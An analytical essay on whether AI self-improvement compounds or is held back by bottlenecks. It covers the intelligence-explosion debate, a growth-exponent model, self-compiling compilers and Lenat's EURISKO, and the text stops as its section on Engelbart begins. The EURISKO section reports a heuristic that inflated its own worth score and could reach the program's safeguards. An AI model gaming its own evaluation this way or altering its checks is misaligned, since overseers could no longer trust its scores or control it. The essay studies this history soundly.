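# Whether self-improvement compounds or is held back by outside bottlenecks

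## What it means for improvement to compound

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help build better AI systems, with or without human involvement. If a better system is also better at improving systems, each gain could bring the next one sooner, and progress could speed up without additional outside effort. Progress could also slow and stop, either because the easy gains run out or because the work is limited by something the system cannot improve, such as chips, experiments or data. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which to expect.

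The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase is still used for a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

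Good's argument has a gap, because every machine could design a better one and the improvements could still add up to only a modest total. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20 per cent better than itself, the next gain is 10 per cent, the one after that is 5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. The series levels off about 46 per cent above the first machine. An explosion also requires that being better at design makes the next gain at least proportionally easier, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad cites the record of computer hardware against it: the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, roughly a 33-million-fold increase, while machine intelligence grew far less. This is decent evidence that large increases in hardware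 produce much smaller increases in intelligence. It bears less directly on how intelligence affects skill at design, which is the link Good needed.

### Flatline or runaway

The modern dispute dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts.

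Yudkowsky explained compounding with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years. An owner who uses it to buy more bonds earns compound interest, because the output of the investment is fed back in as input. Yudkowsky argued that human history lacks one such connection. Natural selection built brains, and brains built science and technology, but technology has not yet rewritten the brain's basic circuitry. An AI program could make the equivalent change to itself. If it found a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses, it could switch to the new method.

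Yudkowsky concluded that a process applied to itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up". He reasoned that natural selection, pushing at a roughly constant strength, had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains that stayed roughly constant had then improved technology at an exponential pace or faster. If the end of that chain fed back into its beginning, progress at a speed humans would find comfortable would require diminishing returns that cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. His examples of flatlining were a compiler that optimises itself once and the program EURISKO, which ran out of useful changes to its own rules, while the process he expected to blow up was a future AI that would pull ahead within weeks or hours.

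This is an inference from two historical curves, which Yudkowsky acknowledged were rough. In the same posts, he doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI, and he took back part of his claim that human knowledge grows exponentially.

Hanson replied that most improvement comes from many contributors and spreads between them, so one system working on itself would account for little of the total. In a later post, he wrote that minds are like cities in that they work because of many interdependent details, and no single theory lets a designer leap ahead. He also did not accept that the feedback was so new, since earlier kinds of growth had also opened new ways to grow, and one has to decide which comparison fits.

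Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used a nuclear reactor to describe the range of positions. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron. In Enrico Fermi's first working pile, in Chicago in December 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not emerged late, the same average would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on both the gain per cycle and the time each cycle takes, called the generation time. Yudkowsky named the corresponding futures for AI a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion. Combustion means continued exponential growth, much like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

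### The growth exponent

A short equation makes the disagreement easier to handle:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the current level of capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the level, so that doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. If p = 0, the level has no effect on the speed and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, a better system improves faster, but less than proportionally. If p = 1, growth is exponential, and if p is above 1, it is faster than exponential.

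After one doubling, the distance to the next is twice as long, and the speed is 2^p times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before: 1.41 times as long at p = 0.5, equally long at p = 1, and 0.71 times as long at p = 1.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the times below.

| Time in months | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
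| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| First ten together | 898 | 120 | 39.7 |
| All doublings, without end | no limit | no limit | 41 |

All three columns describe a closed loop, in which each improvement raises the system's ability to make the next one. At p = 0.5 the system keeps getting better at improving itself but still needs 75 years for ten doublings, so a closed loop is not enough for the kind of compounding Good had in mind.

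In this simple equation, at least, Yudkowsky's narrow middle is wider than he made it sound. Steady exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, which supports him. But values somewhat below 1 give decades of slow progress that neither stops nor runs away, and values slightly above 1 take a long time to run away. At p = 1.05, with the same first doubling of 12 months, the runaway date is 29 years off.

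In the last column the doublings get short so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. The philosopher Toby Ord, who works through this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. Capability may have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, the best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and training data leave out a good deal. Each trip around the loop also takes some minimum time. In the 41-month series the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours and the fortieth less than a minute, which is too short to build a chip factory or train a large model. The equation may still describe a large rise in capability before some other limit takes over, and the 41 months are best read as the date by which that must happen.

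Two cautions about p come from the same work. The first is that its value depends on the scale used to measure A. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The second is that speed may not follow a power of A at all. If it rises as A times the logarithm of A, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time. A measurement of p over a few years is therefore weak evidence about later growth.

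*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term self-sustaining acceleration for the case that matters most here, in which progress keeps speeding up even though every outside input, such as staff and chips, stays constant. This happens when p in the equation is above 1. Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. The strength of a loop with several stages is the product of their elasticities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability) makes an AI system 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 1.2 per cent. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Existing discoveries may also directly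 help or hinder further ones, and p includes this effect too. If it added 0.3, p would be 0.9 and progress would gradually slow.

A one-off speed-up does not compound, though it can matter just as much to the people living through it. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, the world would get a decade of progress every year, but the shape of the progress curve would not change.

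### What a bottleneck does to the loop

So far p has been constant, but in a real loop it can vary. A research team might need ten weeks to produce each new version of a product, six for design and four for a physical test. If an AI system doubles the speed of design, the cycle falls to seven weeks, and another doubling cuts it to five and a half. However fast design becomes, the test still takes four weeks, so new versions can arrive at most two and a half times as often as at the start. If each version brings a similar gain, progress looks like compounding at first, but p then falls towards zero even though design keeps getting faster.

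The test is a bottleneck, an input that the loop does not improve and without which further gains in the other inputs achieve little. How much it limits progress depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If better analysis can replace most tests, the four weeks shrink too. A scarce input only slows progress when σ is above 1, but sets a ceiling on it when σ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs to AI research as human labour, data and three kinds of computing power, or compute: training compute to build a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop, so progress that accelerates at first may not keep accelerating.

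Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for a way around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium will not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod that Fermi has inserted. This is a fair point about effort, but it leaves open whether a way around exists. That may well differ between, say, a shortage of programmers and a shortage of chip factories.

### Substrate, design process and the "self"

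Much of the case for runaway improvement rests on a contrast between brains and computers that mixes the substrate, which is the physical material a system runs on, with the design process, which is the methods and knowledge used to change the system. Neurons are slow and hard to copy, while silicon chips are fast. A programmer can also read how ordinary software stores data and put in a better method, which nobody can do with a brain's memory. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper presents both sides. Those who expect combustion see no reason why moving from carbon to silicon should alter the pattern of growth. Those who expect an explosion reply that humans have never been able to put their gains back into bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, as an AI could. That reply is mostly about access to the system's design, which can vary even when the substrate doesn't. On the same silicon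 chip, a program can be edited in seconds, but changing the circuit layout takes a factory. It should therefore be possible to tell the two explanations apart by looking at cases where only one of them varies.

The "self" in self-improvement is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky reserved the term for an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures and objected to using it for humanity's invention of agriculture. Usage has since loosened, and Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where an AI builds an entirely new system. The programmer Simon Willison, reporting on OpenAI's use of the term in his weblog in 2026, describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors.

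Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks where to draw the boundary of an AI system that depends on so much outside it. An automated loop needs some signal that stands in for a person's judgement of what counts as better. Code and mathematics offer such signals because a computer can check the answer, but choosing what to investigate does not. Salvaggio cites a test from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up but kept going with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a loop of this kind to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Microphone feedback does compound, up to the limit of the amplifier, but it only adds unwanted volume, so the comparison suggests that a loop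 can compound without producing the improvement people wanted.

The test covered agents working alone. Its result would matter less if we drew the boundary around a whole company, where the loop closes more easily because researchers step in when an agent is stuck. But that boundary also includes new staff and new chips, so progress the company bought can be mistaken for progress the system made. A boundary around the world economy includes nearly everything, even shared knowledge, meaning the ideas, data and tools that the wider world produces and any improving system uses.

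There is probably no correct boundary, but one can state which boundary one is using and then put the same four questions to a compiler, a laboratory, a brain or an AI company:

1. What improves? It may be speed, cost, a set of rules or general ability, and a gain in one of these need not bring a gain in another.
2. Does the gain reach the improver? A better product closes the loop only if it makes whoever or whatever designs the next one more capable.
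3. What stays fixed? These inputs are the candidates for a bottleneck. If they were in fact growing, some of the progress belongs to them.
4. What happened? Successive gains may have come faster, kept a steady pace or died away, and the record may be too short to tell.

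## Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. A compiler is itself a program with source code, so it can compile itself if it is written in the language it translates. Corrado Böhm presented such a compiler in his 1952 doctoral thesis, and programmers at MIT built one for the language Lisp about ten years later (Sestoft and Søndergaard, *The Genesis of Mix*, 2024). Self-compilation is one of Yudkowsky's examples of flatlining. It makes a good first case because a compiler already has two of the advantages that people expect of a self-improving AI: it runs on fast silicon, and it can process all of its own source code.

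### The three-stage build

Most compilers also optimise, which means that they produce faster machine code that does the same job. Suppose programmers add a new optimisation to a compiler, and it cuts the running time of every compiled program by 30 per cent. The compiler is itself a compiled program, so it can benefit too, but only if it goes through the process more than once. GCC, a widely used free collection of compilers, does this by default in three stages:

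1. The compiler already on the machine compiles the new source code. The result, stage 1, contains the new optimisation, but its own machine code came from the old compiler and is still slow.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code in, say, 100 seconds. The result, stage 2, contains the optimisation and has also benefited from it.
3. Stage 2 compiles the same source code again, this time in 70 seconds, and produces stage 3.

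The fourth and all later stages would also take 70 seconds. If the gain compounded, the times would instead be 100, 70, 49, 34 seconds and so on.

To see why they don't, let S be the source code and C(S) the machine code that a compiler C makes from it. Stages 1 and 2 run at different speeds, but both are translations of S, so they apply the same rules and give the same output for the same input, which means C₁(S) = C₂(S). The left side is stage 2 and the right side is stage 3, so the two stages are identical and C₂(S) = C₂. Mathematicians call C₂ a fixed point, something that a process returns unchanged.

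The GCC build tests for this fixed point by comparing the files from the last two stages. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a compiler that works properly should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". The GCC installation guide warns that a mismatch normally means stage 2 compiled the source code wrongly.

When a compiler compiles itself, the compiler itself does get faster. But its output doesn't get better, because output quality depends on the compiler's list of optimisations, which the source code holds fixed.

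GCC can get slightly more out of the loop by building a version of itself that counts how often each branch of its code runs, then using those counts to build a better-arranged final version. In old tests on GCC 3.3, this made the compiler about 7 per cent faster. The counts are new information, but a second round would collect nearly the same ones.

The other way is to spend the time saved on searching for better code, as Souper does when it looks for more efficient replacements for short instruction sequences. In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran Souper on 5,000 sequences. The average search took 37 seconds when Souper could generate one instruction for the replacement and 144 seconds when it could generate two, even though they cut off every search at 20 minutes. If each extra instruction makes the search about four times as long, a compiler that runs 1.43 times as fast (100 seconds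 down to 70) has time for a quarter of an instruction more, so this closed loop has a growth exponent close to zero.

### Programs that generate compilers

A stronger kind of self-application uses a partial evaluator, a program that takes another program and part of its input, does all the computation that this part allows, and outputs a simpler program that needs only the rest. For example, given a program that computes xⁿ and the value n = 5, it can output a program that computes x·(x²)² without loops or tests.

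Yoshihiko Futamura saw in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, from 1971, that this could turn interpreters into compilers. An interpreter runs a program directly and has to work out what each line means every time it reaches it, which is slow. It takes two inputs, a program and that program's data. With mix as the name of the partial evaluator, the steps are:

- **mix(interpreter, program) = compiled program.** With the program fixed, what remains of the interpreter takes data and returns the program's results.
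- **mix(mix, interpreter) = compiler.** With the interpreter fixed, what remains of mix turns any program into a compiled one.
- **mix(mix, mix) = compiler generator.** With mix itself fixed, what remains turns any interpreter into a compiler.

Computer scientists call these the Futamura projections. The third, which Futamura added in 1973, implies that the compiler generator, cogen, reproduces itself when given mix as input (cogen(mix) = cogen).

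Nobody got this to work on a useful scale until 1984, when a group in Copenhagen built a partial evaluator named Mix. Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard (1985) described it in *An experiment in partial evaluation*. Their later paper, *Mix* (Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard, 1989), gives timings for a very small programming language. Each row below compares two ways of getting the same result.

| Task | Slower route | Faster route | Speed-up |
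|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program | Interpreter: 21.8 s | Compiled program: 2.7 s | 8.1 |
| Compile the program | mix: 1.4 s | Generated compiler: 0.6 s | 2.4 |
| Make the compiler | mix applied to mix: 15.7 s | cogen: 7.1 s | 2.2 |
| Make cogen | mix applied to mix: 72.3 s | cogen: 49.6 s | 1.5 |

The last row repeats the 100, 70, 70 pattern. Cogen generates an exact copy of itself, so the next round would also take 49.6 seconds. This holds beyond Mix, because Glück (2009) showed that the compiler generators that can reproduce themselves are exactly those that the third projection yields.

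The Copenhagen timings suggest that the speed-ups from the three projections don't multiply, because they apply to different tasks. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) argues that they do, so that if each projection brings a tenfold speed-up, applying all three brings a thousandfold one. In the Copenhagen timings, compiling the program with mix and running it once takes 4.1 seconds, while making a compiler first, then compiling and running, takes 10.4 seconds. The compiled program is the same either way, so the extra level saves time only for someone who has many programs to compile.

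The gain from the first step is also limited. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) includes a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of interpretation, after which the method has nothing left to remove. Jones and colleagues expected large constant speed-ups at best, because Mix relied on essentially one technique, which generalised optimisations that compilers already used.

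The idea that made Mix possible came from its designers, and applying Mix to itself more often would not have produced it. In early 1984, one version after another failed when they applied it to itself, either never finishing or producing something trivial or enormous. One run filled the department's disk. The group then had the idea of marking in advance which parts of a program depend only on the known input. Without that step, the generated compilers were typically a hundred times larger.

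### How fast people improve compilers

People do keep adding new optimisations. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly in jest, that compiler research doubles the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that the research behind them had taken about 36 years.

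In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) used a standard set of benchmark programs to test the claim that compiler improvements double program speed every 18 years. Optimisation made integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years from 1955, these gains are roughly 3 and 5 per cent a year, compared with about 60 per cent a year from hardware under Moore's law. Our World in Data estimates that computing capacity doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. At that pace, hardware improves about 4,000-fold in the 18 years that compilers take to double program speed.

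The test has flaws that could bias the result in either direction. Scott's "unoptimised" integer programs benefited from some older optimisations, which makes compiler progress look smaller. For the scientific programs, the optimised and unoptimised figures came from different compilers, so part of the 8.1 may reflect differences between those compilers. Neither flaw is nearly large enough to close the gap with hardware.

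A more direct test is to compare an old compiler with a new one. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a programmer's blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, another widely used compiler system. The newer version produced code that was mostly 10 to 20 per cent faster, which suggests that the speed of compiled code doubles about every 50 years. It also took more than twice as long to compile with optimisation switched on. The test covered a single library that its programmer had already tuned by hand, so the 50 years is a rough guess. If the result is at all typical, though, a decade of human work made the compiler's output a little better but made the compiler itself slower, when a self-improving loop needs it to get faster.

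Running speed may be the wrong measure. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argued that optimisation is especially useful when it lets programmers use convenient high-level languages without losing efficiency. Compiler writers are programmers too, so some of this benefit would go to the people who make the next improvement, but none of these benchmarks would measure it.

### Optimisations found by AI

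Self-compilation stops producing gains without new optimisations, and AI systems have begun to supply them. Xu and colleagues looked for missed peephole optimisations, which replace a few instructions with a cheaper equivalent. In one case, LLVM raised a number to at least 1, doubled it and then raised the result to at least 16, which made the first step redundant. Their system, LPO, prompts a language model for a better version of a short sequence and passes the answer to a program that tries to prove the two versions equivalent. If the proof fails, LPO gives the model the counterexample and has it try again.

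In eleven months LPO found 62 potential missed optimisations in LLVM. The compiler's developers had fixed 13 and confirmed another 28 by the time of the paper. Better models found more. On a test set of 25 known cases, the smallest model detected 3 and the best detected 21. People still had to generalise each finding and write it into the compiler, though researchers are trying to automate this too. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), for example, tests AI agents on 19 real cases.

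One fix changed the code of more than 3,000 files across 93 projects, but none of the fixes that Xu and colleagues tested made standard benchmark programs significantly faster. They also found no significant difference in benchmark speed between LLVM from December 2024 and LLVM from December 2025. Noise in these tests was around 2 per cent, so they would probably have detected an improvement of about 4 per cent a year, the rate Proebsting's law implies, but not 1.4 per cent a year, the rate implied by a 50-year doubling time.

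*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) gave AI a larger part of the compiler to rewrite. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to propose code changes and keeps those that score well, to redesign LLVM's rules for inlining. Inlining replaces a call to a function with the body of that function. After a day and a half, AlphaEvolve had produced rules that made a Google search program 5.2 per cent smaller than LLVM's human-written rules did. The new rules took 143 lines of code instead of 2,115, but they performed only slightly better than a neural network that Google had trained about two years earlier.

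They also tried to speed up clang, LLVM's own compiler for C and C++. Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off at 2.4 per cent slower than the existing rules. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, failed to beat the existing rules in about a week. It made clang faster, by 0.61 per cent, only when it started from the older model's best attempt.

This experiment comes close to creating a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues report that the time needed to compile and test each candidate limits the search, so a faster compiler would speed up the search for the next improvement. But the effect is small. Even if compiling took up all of a week-long search, a 0.61 per cent gain would save about an hour. For gains to compound steadily, each gain of that size could require only about 0.6 per cent more searching than the last. The searches levelled off, which suggests that the amount of searching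 required rises much faster.

AI therefore removes the reason that self-compilation stops after one pass, but gains still don't compound in a compiler that people have already refined for decades. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models will no doubt find more, but that would help little if the benefit of each finding remains so small.

The compilers that prepare AI models to run on specialised chips may have more room for improvement. Magellan's rules for one step in XLA, one such compiler, beat human-designed ones by 7 per cent. That figure is based on an estimate of the computing resources the resulting program would use, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the rules shorten the training of a model. If they did, the AI that found them would gain computing power.

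## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO at Stanford. The program followed heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could write new heuristics and edit the ones it had. A compiler, by contrast, keeps the same list of optimisations however often it compiles itself.

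EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for discovering mathematics. AM started with the basic ideas of set theory and 243 heuristics, and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But it could not produce new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up, and its discoveries dwindled. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject for the program to explore.

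### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO stores each concept as a record with named slots. The record for an energy gun in a war game, for example, has slots for its weapon type, the damage it does and who entered it. It also has scores from 0 to 1,000, called worths, that reflect how useful the concept has been. Heuristics are records too, with slots for their conditions, their actions and their past results. A heuristic that edits records can therefore edit other heuristics.

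The program keeps a list of tasks, called an agenda, for each topic. It takes the highest-rated task, gathers the heuristics that might help, runs them and records what happened. Heuristics can also put new tasks on the agenda. Lenat describes what happened to one heuristic, H12:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a good record, so it added the task of generalising H12.
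2. When the task came up, a further heuristic looked at H12's quick relevance test, a cheap check of whether a heuristic is worth considering. The test joined its conditions with AND. The heuristic replaced AND with OR and saved the result as H12′.
3. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test ran no faster.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another was never to generalise the quick test. Since most such lessons are wrong or too sweeping, EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

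This is a closed loop, because it left EURISKO better at editing heuristics. The improvement was small, since knowing that one kind of edit is bad saves some time but doesn't supply a good edit.

### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game. Entrants in its national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a space fleet and more than a hundred pages of rules to follow. Lenat encoded the game by hand as 146 concepts and supplied an ordinary starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then varied the design, simulated battles and looked for differences that might explain why one fleet beat another. It turned these differences into heuristics about fleet design, which guided the next round of changes.

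The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, but after four exchanges EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1. EURISKO won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

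The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless, but it won again. One heuristic from the first year was that the best choice in fleet design is usually near, but not at, an extreme. In the second year, this quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on EURISKO, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the tournament if he entered again, and he agreed to stay away.

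The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO's earlier gains made later ones easier. But it comes from a single game, and much of what EURISKO had found was loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO also had a lot of help from Lenat. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The program ran for 1,300 hours in all, so he must have done this roughly a hundred times. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, while Lenat spotted the value of some that it had missed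 and caught errors that would have wasted much of its time.

EURISKO spent about ten times as long designing three-dimensional microchips, which stack their components in layers. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982) that three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules. People made important choices here too. The program began with the movement of individual charge carriers, but James Gibbons, the project's electronics expert, decided that this was too detailed, and the group switched to the paths that current takes. A systematic search then happened to find a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When the group went back to heuristics, those about symmetry led almost immediately to a device that computes two logical functions at once.

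Designing a better fleet or circuit did not make EURISKO better at discovery. For the gains to compound, it had to improve its own methods, and its results there were much weaker.

### Where self-modification went wrong

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. In fact, it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture.

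This was a serious problem because EURISKO used worths to decide which heuristics to rely on, so a heuristic that inflated its own worth could misdirect later improvements. It was also hard to prevent, since heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. To protect against false worths, Lenat finally had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. EURISKO could still change how it searched.

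Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as editable records, hoping EURISKO would improve it. Every attempt produced bugs. EURISKO did slightly better with ordinary functions in Lisp, the language it was written in. It found that EQUAL, which tests whether two things have the same contents, can sometimes be replaced by EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object. Most of the swaps it made in its own code were useless or caused errors, but a few were improvements.

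### How far to trust the record

Nearly all of this account comes from Lenat, and other researchers had doubts about how he reported his work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM* that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Without knowing what a program did, readers cannot tell how much of its success came from the published heuristics and how much from its programmer's undocumented choices.

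Lenat accepted much of this. He conceded that the 243 published heuristics were really about 150 pieces of code, some of them very big, and that some of the obscure parts were central to how AM worked. Those parts wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, and he denied that they contained anything specific to mathematics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich still called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

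EURISKO was even harder to check because Lenat never released its source code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, said that nobody had reproduced the results and that EURISKO might have been a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

EURISKO's source code turned up in November 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) describes finding it in a public archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected Lenat's directories until his death. The programmer seveno4 provides a copy, in the repository *EURISKO*, that runs on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used. White_Flame reports that it needed "almost no changes".

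The papers were therefore based on a real, working program. But getting it to run does not show how much of its success came from Lenat. To find out, someone would have to run it without his regular pruning and see whether it still designs winning fleets. Even that might not settle the matter, because Lenat's later work, done on computers at Xerox, is probably lost, and the recovered version may not be the one that won.

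### Why the gains ran out

AM had raised hopes of much more, but *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) notes that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared", and EURISKO did not change that. Lenat's 1983 paper gives totals instead of rates over time, so it is hard to say exactly how EURISKO's progress slowed, and there is not enough data to estimate a growth exponent.

EURISKO's totals were modest. In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute the inverse of a function before first using that inverse. This is useful in arithmetic but does little to help find the next heuristic. Lenat was disappointed that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In *Traveller*, the agenda got shorter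 as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days EURISKO merged it back into the general agenda for games.

Part of the problem was that new heuristics were hard to test. Lenat estimated that testing one takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because EURISKO may have to create and test a dozen concepts just to see whether the heuristic helps. Improving its heuristics was therefore much slower than improving a fleet. EURISKO also depended on simulations for its experiments. As Lenat pointed out, a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws but not Einstein's.

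Lenat first attributed the difficulty to how the programs represented knowledge, an explanation he developed further with John Seely Brown. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change worked much less often. The problem was worse for heuristics, many of which had conditions or actions that filled more than a page. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown acknowledge that learning new heuristics was much harder than expected.

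The remedy was to split each heuristic into many small slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high proportion of edits began to produce useful heuristics again. This change in the design process made the program easier to modify without requiring a different substrate. But people did most of the work, over about six years. EURISKO had also started to propose new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found, though Lenat described this as rare.

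A better representation got EURISKO working, but people still had to enter new concepts by hand for every field. Lenat came to think that the program's real problem was how little it knew. That would fit his view in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) that heuristics are "compiled hindsight". If heuristics summarise experience, a program that has used up the experience in its small simulated world has little left to build new ones from. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to hand-code common-sense knowledge for programs to use. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible, and it fits his own emphasis on shared knowledge.

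Cyc grew to 25 million axioms, or basic statements, according to a company figure cited in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on their debate. But it did not lead to a self-improving AI, which is some evidence that EURISKO needed more than a large stock of hand-written facts. The evidence would be stronger if Lenat had given those facts to a program like EURISKO. That was the original plan, according to White_Flame, but Cyc mainly used them to answer questions by logical deduction.

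Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He accepted that its loop was more closed than any before it, because its heuristics could modify even the heuristics that did the modifying. But he argued that its changes were either blind or the product of simple procedures. On this view, good heuristics come from a deeper ability that EURISKO did not have and could not build from the rules it could edit.

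H12 supports him, since EURISKO swapped AND for OR without taking into account what the test was for. But his description is too harsh for some of EURISKO's other work. In a simulation of evolution, animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly once heuristics guided the mutations. One animal developed thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. EURISKO could evidently learn which changes work in a particular field, but it was much worse at learning how to learn.

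Lenat's and Yudkowsky's explanations are also hard to separate, because a program with information about a rule's purpose would make fewer blind changes to it. Today's AI agents that edit their own code may be a better test than Cyc, since they start with extensive knowledge from human writing. EURISKO had fast code and could edit nearly all of it, but it still depended on one expert to judge which of its ideas were good.

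## Engelbart's laboratory and the role of shared knowledge

Almost twenty years before EURISKO, the engineer Douglas Engelbart planned an improvement loop in which people would do all the thinking. They would build computer tools for intellectual work, then use those tools to build better ones. Engelbart worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, where his group later invented the computer mouse and demonstrated much of what office workers now do on a screen. If giving toolmakers better tools were enough to make progress compound, it should have compounded in this laboratory.

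### The plan of 1962

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart argued that people solve hard problems by combining their brains with language, methods of working, training, and physical aids such as pens and computers. Someone with a modern city-dweller's brain but none of this background could not request a library book or drive through traffic. Engineers can redesign all of these aids without changing the brain. Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what held people back, and he saw no reason why gains in thinking should fall short of the gains in travel since horses and sailing ships.

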